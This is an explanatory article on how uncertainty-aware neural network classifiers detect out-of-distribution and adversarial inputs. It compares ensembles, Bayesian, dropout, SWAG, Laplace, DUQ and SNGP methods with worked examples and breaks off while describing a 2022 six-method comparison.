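# Do uncertainty-aware deep networks detect unusual inputs, and how does the geometry of the data affect it?

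## What is an edge case, and what would it mean for a network to notice one?

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed list of classes. An uncertainty-aware model is a network that also outputs a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) observe that people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives them the chance to step in before anyone acts on the prediction. This only helps if the reported uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and whether that depends on the shape the training data take in the space of possible inputs.

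On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car's software classified the objects it detected as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant an unknown object. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds, the label switched several times between "other" and vehicle, then changed to bicycle, to "other", and back to bicycle. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

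The label "other" marked an object as unknown, and the software gave the woman this label for part of that time. This didn't help her, because the software assumed that an "other" object was standing still. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so the changing labels made its prediction of her path worse. When the software finally registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in for fear of false alarms. The NTSB also blamed the distracted operator and Uber's safety culture. Its account concerns the system's design, not the contents of its training data, so the case doesn't test any uncertainty method, but it does show that a warning is of little use until someone has decided how the machine should respond to it.

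### Kinds of edge case

An edge case is an input that the training data did not prepare the model for. Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, use the term for out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples, which need separate treatment.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides OOD inputs in the usual way, into covariate and semantic shifts. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels are still among those the model was trained on, for example when it receives typed characters instead of handwritten ones, or cartoons instead of photographs. Under semantic shift, the input belongs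 to a class that was not in the training data, as when a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. Semantic shifts range from near OOD, where the new class resembles the old ones (a wolf, for the same network), to far OOD, where it does not (the aeroplane), with no sharp line between them.

The woman in Tempe is closer to covariate shift, since "pedestrian" was on the list. But the same scene can be either kind of shift, depending on what the list contains. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, apparently drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke, and that Zoox recalled its fleet. The smoke is a covariate shift for a classifier of road users, because a fire engine behind smoke is still a fire engine. It is a semantic shift for a system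 that should avoid the smoke itself but has no class for it.

A sufficiently robust model could still give the right answer under a covariate shift, so a detector that flagged every such input would often interrupt it unnecessarily. Under a semantic shift, none of the model's available answers is right, and the only good outcome is to flag the input. Li and colleagues also point out that an outlier may be a rare sample from the training distribution, so not every unusual input is OOD.

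An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Given an input *x* with true class *y*, the attacker searches for a small change *δ* such that the model assigns *x* + *δ* to a class other than *y*, while a person would still label it *y*. Here too, the correct label is one of the classes the model can choose from. An adversarial change differs from smoke drifting across a road because the attacker chooses it to make the model fail.

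### Why a high probability need not mean familiarity

A classifier works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the input into a list of internal activations, the features, and its last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit. A formula known as the softmax then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities sum to one over only the listed classes, and they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.982, and so do logits of −6 and −10. The softmax therefore discards any information about the input that the overall level of the logits might have contained.

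A probability of 0.98 for "cat" means that, if the choice is between cat and dog, the features favour cat. It doesn't guarantee that the picture resembles anything in the training set. Li and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane, which looks like neither animal, but which a cat–dog classifier may label confidently if it happens to contain whatever features separate cats from dogs. Training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes animals from aircraft. Conversely, an uncertain prediction doesn't mean the input is unusual. A model may give similar probabilities to 4 and 9 for a scrawled digit halfway between them, even when the digit is typical of the handwriting it was trained on.

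### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

The scrawled digit should produce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data. The aeroplane should produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data. The usual way to tell the two apart is to check whether several plausible models agree. These models, called members, may be separately trained networks or different settings of one network's weights.

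The measuring instrument is entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, and it splits exactly in two:

predictive entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty and measures how much the members disagree. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as the expected drop in uncertainty about the prediction from learning the right parameters. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) traces this use of mutual information to Houlsby and colleagues. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding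 Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, recommended it over predictive entropy because predictive entropy does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Two members and two classes are enough to see how the split behaves (all values in nats):

| The two members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
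| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), and therefore the same predictive entropy. In the first row, both predictions give the two classes equal probability, while in the second they strongly favor opposite classes. Only mutual information distinguishes the two rows.

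The third row illustrates a criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg report from the literature. The members favour different classes, but only weakly, and mutual information is close to zero. One alternative is to compare the members pair by pair using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), which measures how far a distribution *p* departs from another, *q*. It is about 4.50 for the pair in the second row and 0.08 for the pair in the third. However, the KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single member that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the result. Penrod and colleagues use an averaged version of the KL divergence alongside entropy. They also use the name "epistemic entropy" for what is usually called predictive entropy, which can be confusing because the quantity contains both kinds of uncertainty.

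In the last row of the table, both members are confident and agree, so every measure is at or near its minimum. If the input is the aeroplane, no measure computed from these outputs will flag it. Disagreement reveals ignorance only where ignorance makes the members differ, and we need experiments to find out whether it does so on unfamiliar inputs, because the formula doesn't determine this. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the class of models and the features one chooses.

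### Detection as a score and a threshold

A network "notices" an edge case only in the sense that some procedure computes a single number, the score, from the input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be predictive entropy, mutual information, or the distance between the input's features and those of the training data. The designer normally has to set the threshold using only in-distribution inputs, because the unusual inputs are not available in advance.

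Two figures summarise how well a score does. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. A perfect score achieves 1 and coin-tossing achieves 0.5. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. (The "false positives" in its name are OOD inputs that pass for normal ones.)

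Suppose that nineteen in-distribution inputs score 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, a twentieth scores 60, and five OOD inputs score 21, 31, 50, 80 and 90. These make 100 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. The five OOD inputs score higher in 10, 15, 19, 20 and 20 of their pairs, or 84 in all, so the AUROC is 0.84. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, nineteen of the twenty, the threshold must be 38. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 21 and 31, so FPR@95 is 40%. Now suppose that a second detector gives the in-distribution inputs the same scores but gives the OOD inputs 9, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The first OOD input scores higher in 4 of its pairs and the other four in all 20 of theirs, so the AUROC is again 0.84, but the detector accepts only one of the five and FPR@95 is 20%. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore behave quite differently at the threshold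 someone will actually use.

Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one in a thousand inputs is OOD, the first detector, run on 100,000 inputs at the same threshold, would detect about 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Uber decided to delay braking because of a similar problem with false alarms.

### The shape of the data

Penrod and colleagues argue that the geometry of the data may determine which method works. Following their argument requires a few terms. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 axes. The number of axes is the ambient dimension. Almost every point in such a space is meaningless static, and the images people care about lie on or near a much thinner surface called the data manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally,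 and the co-dimension is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. The linear span is the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains the data, and it need not pass through the origin.

Three shapes drawn on a sheet of paper show how these quantities come apart.

| Data in the plane | Ambient dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Co-dimension | Dimension of linear span |
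|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled disc | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Straight line | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curved arc | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A step in any direction from a point inside the disc stays among the data. On the line or the arc, only steps forwards or backwards do, and any other step is off-manifold, in a direction the data do not vary in. Unlike the line, the arc bends, so both coordinates change along it and no flat subspace smaller than the whole plane contains it. A result proved for data on a line need not hold for data on an arc, even though their co-dimension is the same.

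If the paper lies on a table in a room, the ambient dimension becomes three. The arc still has intrinsic dimension one and a two-dimensional span, but its co-dimension is now two. The centre of the arc's circle is off the manifold but inside the span. A point above the table is outside both.

The dimension of the space that a dataset spans is easily confused with the dataset's intrinsic dimension. The half moons, a standard toy dataset, consist of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Penrod and colleagues treat the dataset as full-dimensional, with co-dimension zero, because the data vary significantly along both input axes. But a perfectly thin arc, which is one-dimensional, also varies along both axes, so this variation shows only that the data span the plane. The crescents have co-dimension zero because scatter thickens them, and if the scatter is slight, they look two-dimensional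 only from close up. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, which is why people say that images lie "on or near" a manifold, and why an estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on the scale at which one looks.

Distance from the training data does not fully describe how an input is unusual. If the training points lie along a segment of a straight line, one new input may lie on the same line, well past the last point, and another may lie the same distance off to one side. Both are OOD and equally far from the training data, but the first continues a direction in which the training data varied, while the second departs in a direction about which the training data contain no information.

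## How do the main methods produce their uncertainty?

Most of the methods described here average the predictions from several settings of a network's weights. Whether those predictions disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how the method obtains the settings. DUQ and SNGP instead use one network and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Penrod and colleagues tested all of these methods except variational inference and the Laplace approximation.

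The weights, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. They start at random values, and training changes them to lower a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct labels low probability. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves the weights a short step downhill, and repeats. The loss forms a landscape over all possible weights, with many valleys. The bottom of a valley is a minimum, and the region from which downhill steps lead to it is its basin. Networks from different minima can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on other inputs. But different minima can also compute exactly the same function, as when one network is a copy of another with its hidden units renumbered.

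### Separately trained networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole training set, shuffled in its own order. To classify an input, one runs all *M* networks and averages their probabilities:

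*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*(*y* | *x*, θₘ)

Predictive entropy and mutual information then follow from the members' outputs, as in the two-member table above. The original recipe also includes the option of training each network on adversarially altered copies of its examples. Penrod and colleagues left this step out and relied on random initialisation alone.

The networks in an ensemble are trained independently, so each settles in its own low-loss region. They share an architecture, a loss and a training set, and nothing in training pushes them apart, so they differ only by chance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that performance got worse with bagging, which might increase the differences by training each network on a different random resample of the data. The probable reason is that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. An ensemble of *M* networks needs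 *M* times as much storage and computation as one network, for both training and prediction, although the members can run in parallel.

### Sampling from a posterior

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings. The designer chooses a prior *p*(θ), typically one that favours small weights, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data *D* to give the posterior:

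*p*(θ | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | θ) *p*(θ)

The prediction is an average over the posterior, which in practice means an average over *S* samples from it:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) *p*(θ | *D*) dθ ≈ (1/*S*) Σₛ *p*(*y* | *x*, θₛ)

The sampled networks act as the members of an ensemble, so *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial, treats Bayesian neural networks as a special case of ensemble learning. The negative logarithm of the posterior is the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights (weight decay) and a constant. The minima of this penalized loss are therefore the peaks of the posterior, and the highest peak is the MAP solution, which ordinary training approximates. A deep ensemble takes one network near each of several peaks and counts their predictions equally. A true Bayesian average would count each region of weights in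 proportion to its total probability, so a broad peak could contribute more than a taller but narrower one.

The constant of proportionality requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the constant by treating the weights as the position of a ball that rolls without friction over the loss landscape. In each round, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(−Δ*E*)). Δ*E* is the change in the ball's total energy, which would be zero if the simulation were exact. This calculation uses only differences in the log posterior, so the unknown constant cancels. In a long enough run, the accepted positions are samples from the exact posterior.

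Each small step of HMC needs the slope of the loss on the entire training set, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues consider intractable for modern networks (*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, 2019). According to Gillis and Trappenberg, researchers now use large HMC runs mainly as a reference, and these runs confirm that the approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the true posterior.

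In principle, HMC can sample around every minimum of the loss, but in practice it may never gain enough energy to cross the high-loss region between one minimum and the next. Penrod and colleagues note that their HMC network, like their dropout and SWAG networks, explored only the surroundings of a single minimum. Their results for "Bayesian neural networks" therefore apply to local sampling, and not necessarily to the whole posterior.

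Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution *q* and adjusts *q* until it fits. In the common version, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to Blundell and colleagues, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each training step draws the weights as *w* = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and then adjusts μ and σ by gradient steps so as to maximise

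E_q[log *p*(*D* | θ)] − KL(*q*(θ) ‖ *p*(θ))

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. Maximising their difference is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from *q* to the true posterior. The method doubles the number of trainable parameters, and each prediction requires sampling the weights several times and running a forward pass for each sample.

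A Gaussian has one peak, so all the sampled networks lie around one setting of the weights. Treating the weights as independent narrows their range further. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, the posterior is a long ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls. Independent Gaussians cannot match this diagonal shape. The KL divergence heavily penalises *q* for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the Gaussians shrink to fit the ridge's width, and the sampled networks vary less than the data allow.

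### Exploring around one trained network

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, originally to prevent overfitting. After training, one normally switches it off and scales the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In Monte Carlo dropout, an input passes through the network *T* times, each time with a new random mask *z*ₜ, whose entries are 1 with the keep probability and 0 otherwise. The mask turns each trained weight matrix **M** into **W**ₜ = **M** diag(*z*ₜ), and the prediction is the average of the *T* outputs. The method doesn't change the trained network, so it works on any network already trained with dropout. Each prediction requires *T* passes, which can run at the same time.

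Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, with masked weight matrices as *q*. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this Bayesian interpretation because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, and designers often choose the dropout rate without reference to the data. They found it more natural to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. Their objection doesn't refute the proof, since the matrices **M** do depend on the data. But with a fixed rate, only the matrices can adapt, and the masks are just as random after a million examples as after a hundred. This is a good reason not to take the size of the reported uncertainty too literally.

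Even a single layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible dropout masks, and Gal and Ghahramani describe their approximate distribution over the weights as highly multimodal, meaning that it has many peaks. These peaks arise because each column of weights is either kept or set to zero. Every sampled network is a copy of the same trained network with some units removed, so the peaks are not separate minima found by training.

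SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian, gets its members from the path that SGD takes. Starting from a trained network, Maddox and colleagues continue SGD with a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights wander around the basin and do not settle at the bottom. At regular intervals, usually once per epoch (one pass through the training data), the algorithm updates the running average of the weights, θ̄, and of their squares. It also stores the last *K* deviations of the weights from their running average as the columns of a matrix **D**. The averages give a variance for each weight, Σ_diag = average(θ²) − θ̄². A new member is then

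θ = θ̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ *z*₁ + (1/√(2(*K* − 1))) **D** *z*₂

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are vectors of standard Gaussian noise.

SWAG needs both noise terms because the variances of individual weights don't capture correlations between them. Suppose that SGD visits the settings (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for two weights. Each weight has a variance of 2/3. If we used only these variances, as independent Gaussians do, we would sample points near (1, 1) as often as points near (1, −1), although SGD never went near (1, 1). The columns of **D** all point along the line through (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the second noise term adds variation only in that direction. Combining the two terms lets SWAG partly capture the correlation.

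SWAG needs one training run with some extra epochs, storage for *K* + 2 sets of weights, and one pass per sampled network. Many networks also need an update for each sample because they use batch normalisation, which rescales activations according to their averages over the data. Maddox and colleagues found that deep networks do not meet the assumptions of an earlier theoretical argument for treating the path of SGD as a sample from the posterior. They rely instead on measurements in which the posterior was approximately Gaussian within a basin, in the directions the path explores. The sampled networks all come from that one basin. MultiSWAG, which Gillis and Trappenberg include in their survey, combines SWAG with a deep ensemble by fitting Gaussians in several basins.

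The Laplace approximation requires no further training. Near a minimum θ\*, the loss is approximately quadratic, with its curvature given by the Hessian matrix **H**. Treating the loss as a negative log posterior gives a Gaussian posterior with mean θ\* and covariance **H**⁻¹, which is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. For a network with a million weights, **H** has a trillion entries. The last-layer version needs a much smaller matrix because it freezes the earlier layers and treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

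With two classes, the last layer computes a single logit from the features φ(*x*). Under the approximation, this logit has a mean *m*, the ordinary network's output, and a variance *v* = φ(*x*)ᵀ**Σ**φ(*x*), where **Σ** is the covariance of the last layer's weights. A standard formula then gives the averaged probability without any sampling:

*p* ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* / √(1 + π*v*/8)))

A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when its variance *v* is zero and 0.71 when *v* is 50. The last-layer approximation describes only the neighbourhood of one minimum of the loss, but with frozen features and weight decay the last layer's loss has only one. Its limitation is that every possible last layer receives the same features, so if the earlier layers give the aeroplane the features of a cat, the approximation cannot distinguish them.

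### Measuring distance in one pass

DUQ and SNGP start from a different idea of what uncertainty should be. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, derives the prediction that minimises expected error when labels outside the training domain may be as unfavourable as possible. This prediction is a weighted average of the network's output and equal probabilities for every class, with the weight on the network's output equal to the probability that the input lies inside the domain. The paper concludes that a network needs some measure of how far an input is from its training data.

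DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) has no softmax. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give each class *c* a centroid **e**_c, a typical position for inputs of that class, and a trainable matrix **W**_c, which maps the features *f*(*x*) into the space of the centroid. A kernel turns the distance between the two into a number between 0 and 1:

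*K*_c(*x*) = exp(−‖**W**_c *f*(*x*) − **e**_c‖² / (2*n*σ²))

Here *n* is the length of the centroid vector and σ is a length scale chosen by the designer. DUQ predicts the class with the highest kernel value and uses the distance to that class's centroid as the uncertainty. If σ is 0.5, the kernel value is 0.82 when the mean squared difference per coordinate is 0.1, and 0.02 when it is 2. The kernel values do not have to sum to one, so they can all be near zero at once. This means that DUQ, unlike a softmax, can indicate that no class fits.

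Training pulls each example towards the centroid of its own class and away from the others. The loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

*L* = −Σ_c [*y*_c log *K*_c + (1 − *y*_c) log(1 − *K*_c)]

where *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The centroids are moving averages: after each batch they keep between 99% and 99.9% of their old value and take the rest from the new examples. Because the loss gives the network no reason to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the centroids, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty:

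λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c *K*_c‖² − 1)²

The term inside the norm measures how quickly the summed kernel values change as the input changes. The penalty discourages both too much and too little sensitivity. A one-sided version that only discouraged excessive sensitivity worked noticeably worse in the paper's experiments. But the paper calls its explanation for this speculative, because the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to the gradient. For an image with 784 pixels, the gradient at any point is a single direction, so the penalty leaves the other 783 unconstrained.

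DUQ has no ensemble members whose disagreement could be measured, so it can't provide mutual information. Its inventors state that they have no formal way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Penrod and colleagues needed both, so as a practical choice they used the distance to the nearest centroid as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the kernel values, rescaled into probabilities, as aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction takes one forward pass, but training takes more computation than usual because of the gradient penalty.

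SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer of an ordinary network with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the layers before it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. Liu and colleagues use the kernel exp(−‖*h* − *h*′‖²/2), where *h* and *h*′ are the features of two inputs, so the correlation fades as the features move apart. In the simplest case, with one noiseless observation, the variance at a distance *d* from the observation is 1 − exp(−*d*²). It is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, and far away it approaches 1, its value before we saw any data.

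An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. SNGP instead passes the features through a fixed layer of *D* random cosines, Φ(*h*) = √(2/*D*) cos(−**W***h* + **b**), and trains an ordinary linear layer on top. The Laplace approximation then supplies the covariance **Σ**ₖ of the weights for each class *k*:

**Σ**ₖ⁻¹ = **I** + Σᵢ *p*ᵢₖ(1 − *p*ᵢₖ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ, with logit variance Φ(*x*)ᵀ**Σ**ₖΦ(*x*)

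The sum runs over the training examples, and *p*ᵢₖ is the probability the network gives to class *k* for example *i*. Each example reduces the variance in the direction of its own Φ, with a weight of 0.25 if the network gives the class a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. SNGP is thus close to a last-layer Laplace approximation, except that the cosines keep the length of Φ near 1, so the logit variance depends on where the features lie and not on how large they are.

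Measuring distance between features is useful only if different inputs have different features. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can stretch any vector. Many modern networks have residual layers, which add a correction *g*(*x*) to their input *x*. If *g* stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1, then two inputs a distance *d* apart end up between (1 − α)*d* and (1 + α)*d* apart. These factors multiply from layer to layer. After ten layers with α = 0.1, the distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original value. With α = 0.5, the lower limit falls to about 0.001, so different inputs could still end up with almost the same features.

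The output for each class is a logit with a mean and a variance. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, associates the mean with distance to the decision boundary (the border between classes) and the variance with distance to the training data, and recommends using both. Penrod and colleagues drew random logits from the distribution with this mean and variance and treated them as members of an ensemble. These members share one set of features rather than being separate networks, and the variance formula alone determines how much they differ.

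### Costs and early rankings

The table compares each method with a single ordinary network.

| Method | Training | Passes per prediction | Storage | What makes the members differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | *M* runs | *M* | *M* networks | Different minima |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many passes over the full data for each sample | *S* | *S* networks | Different minima in principle, often one neighbourhood in practice |
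| Variational inference | One run with twice the parameters | *S* | 2 networks | One neighbourhood |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | *T* | 1 network | Random masks on one trained network |
| SWAG | One run plus extra epochs | *S* | *K* + 2 networks | One basin |
| Last-layer Laplace | One run plus a curvature calculation | 1 | 1 network and a covariance matrix | One neighbourhood, last layer only |
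| DUQ | One run with a gradient penalty | 1 | 1 network and the centroids | No members |
| SNGP | One run with normalisation | 1 | 1 network and covariance matrices | Random logits from one network |

Each of these methods compared well with others in the paper that introduced it. In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout. In 2019, Maddox and colleagues reported that SWAG gave test labels higher probability than dropout and several other methods. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues reported that DUQ matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting OOD images on selected pairs of datasets, and Liu and colleagues reported that SNGP was competitive with ensembles. Each method's inventors ran these comparisons on the networks and datasets of the time, so the rankings may not hold today.

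In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard, and they say the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that explore several minima. But they also give DUQ and some related single-pass methods a top rating for OOD detection. If both judgements are right, disagreement between minima is only one way to detect unusual inputs.

### Cheaper ensembles in 2026

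The price of deep ensembles has led researchers to look for ways of getting diverse members from a single network. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, attach *K* separate last layers, or heads, to one frozen set of features, so that a prediction needs only one pass through the rest of the network. Heads that learn the same labels from the same features tend to converge on the same function, and their mutual information then disappears. To prevent this, each head first computes a short vector of *D* numbers, and training adds a penalty on correlations between these vectors:

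Ω = (1/*KD*) ‖**Z**ᵀ**Z**/*N* − **I**‖²

Each row of **Z** contains the vectors of all the heads for one of *N* examples, after subtracting the average. The penalty is zero when every coordinate has a variance of one and no two coordinates are correlated.

They compared this method with a full ensemble, each with ten members, using a small network trained on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The variance between the heads' predictions was 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for the full ensemble and 0.00005 for heads with a simpler penalty on their weights. The heads' probabilities also matched their accuracy better than a single network's did, though not as well as the full ensemble's.

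The gain in diversity did not improve detection. On the five classes left out of training, the heads' AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.62 for a single network's highest softmax probability and 0.67 for the full ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, the single network did best at 0.72, followed by the full ensemble at 0.67 and the heads at 0.61. With a stronger network, the heads scored 0.858 on near-OOD and 0.912 on far-OOD images, nearly the same as the highest softmax probability (0.859 and 0.909). Gillis, Spadon and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the features, arguing that diverse heads help only if the features already separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

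Perturb-and-Correct, which Quint (2026) introduced in *Perturb and Correct*, also begins with a finished network. For each new member, it adds random noise to the weights of a hidden layer, which changes that layer's activations from *h* to *h̃*. It then refits the next layer's weights **W** and offsets **b** so that they undo the damage on a sample of training inputs:

minimise Σₓ ‖**W***h̃*(*x*) + **b** − (**W**₀*h*(*x*) + **b**₀)‖² + λ‖**W** − **W**₀‖² + λ‖**b** − **b**₀‖²

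where **W**₀ and **b**₀ are the original values. The members therefore nearly agree on familiar inputs by construction and are free to differ elsewhere. They all descend from a single trained solution, as SWAG's do, but the refitting step allows them to move further from it without losing accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over three trained networks, Quint reports a near-OOD AUROC of 0.916, against 0.911 for an ensemble of five networks, and an FPR@95 of 33%, against 40%. For far-OOD images, the AUROCs were 0.951 and 0.946. The five-network ensemble classified familiar images more accurately, at 96.6% against 95.6%. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the members added at most about 100 seconds. Quint compares this with about 400,500 seconds for fifty separate networks, but the ensemble in the accuracy comparison had only five, which would take about 40,000 seconds,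 so the saving is roughly fivefold. There is no saving at prediction time, because each member still has to run.

Results were less consistent elsewhere. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a simple distance measure in feature space beat Perturb-and-Correct on both near- and far-OOD images. In tests where the network predicted the motion of simulated robots, the AUROC for the most unusual movements was 0.998 for one robot, Ant, but 0.343 for another, Humanoid, which is below the 0.5 expected from chance. Quint's analysis shows that an unusual input can go unnoticed if the noise's effect on its activations can be predicted from the training sample. The refitted layer then cancels the change there too, and the members agree.

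## What did the 2022 comparison of six methods find?

Researchers usually rank uncertainty methods on particular datasets, but these rankings don't show which method to choose for a new dataset. In a poster at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Penrod and colleagues reported their search for a property of the data that would predict this. They trained a deep ensemble, a Bayesian neural network, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout, DUQ and SNGP on three datasets, and tested each model on OOD inputs and adversarial examples. They concluded that a method's success depends on the geometry of the data manifold, and above all on whether its co-dimension is zero.

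### Three datasets and six models

The half moons have two classes, one for each crescent. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes. Its OOD images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same 28-by-28 format. Penrod and colleagues built the third dataset to imitate the thin manifold on which images lie. It consists of clusters of points from two classes along a horizontal line in the plane.

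| | Half moons | Line | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Ambient dimension | 2 | 2 | 784 |
| Co-dimension, in the paper's account | 0 | 1 | High |
| Network | Two hidden layers of 20 units | Two hidden layers of 20 units | Three convolutional layers |
| OOD inputs | Distant clusters placed by hand | Distant clusters placed by hand | Fashion-MNIST |
| Adversarial inputs | Gradient attack | Random shifts along or off the line | Gradient attack |

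The dropout networks for the two small datasets had 128 units per layer instead of 20. The ensemble had 30 networks on MNIST and 20 on the line. On MNIST, SWAG drew 30 samples and dropout made 100 passes.

Penrod and colleagues seem to have trained the Bayesian network differently for the line and for MNIST. According to the main text, they sampled the posterior by HMC, and the appendix gives matching settings for the line: one chain, 1,000 warm-up steps and 50 sampled networks. For MNIST, however, the appendix lists an optimiser, a learning rate, batches of 64 images and a KL divergence term for the weights. Variational inference normally uses an optimiser and a KL term, but HMC uses neither. The MNIST network was therefore probably variational, and its results are weak evidence about HMC.

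### What the three measures capture

For a model with *M* members, Penrod and colleagues computed three numbers for each input:

aleatoric entropy = −(1/*M*) Σₘ Σ_c *p*(*c* | *x*, θₘ) ln *p*(*c* | *x*, θₘ)

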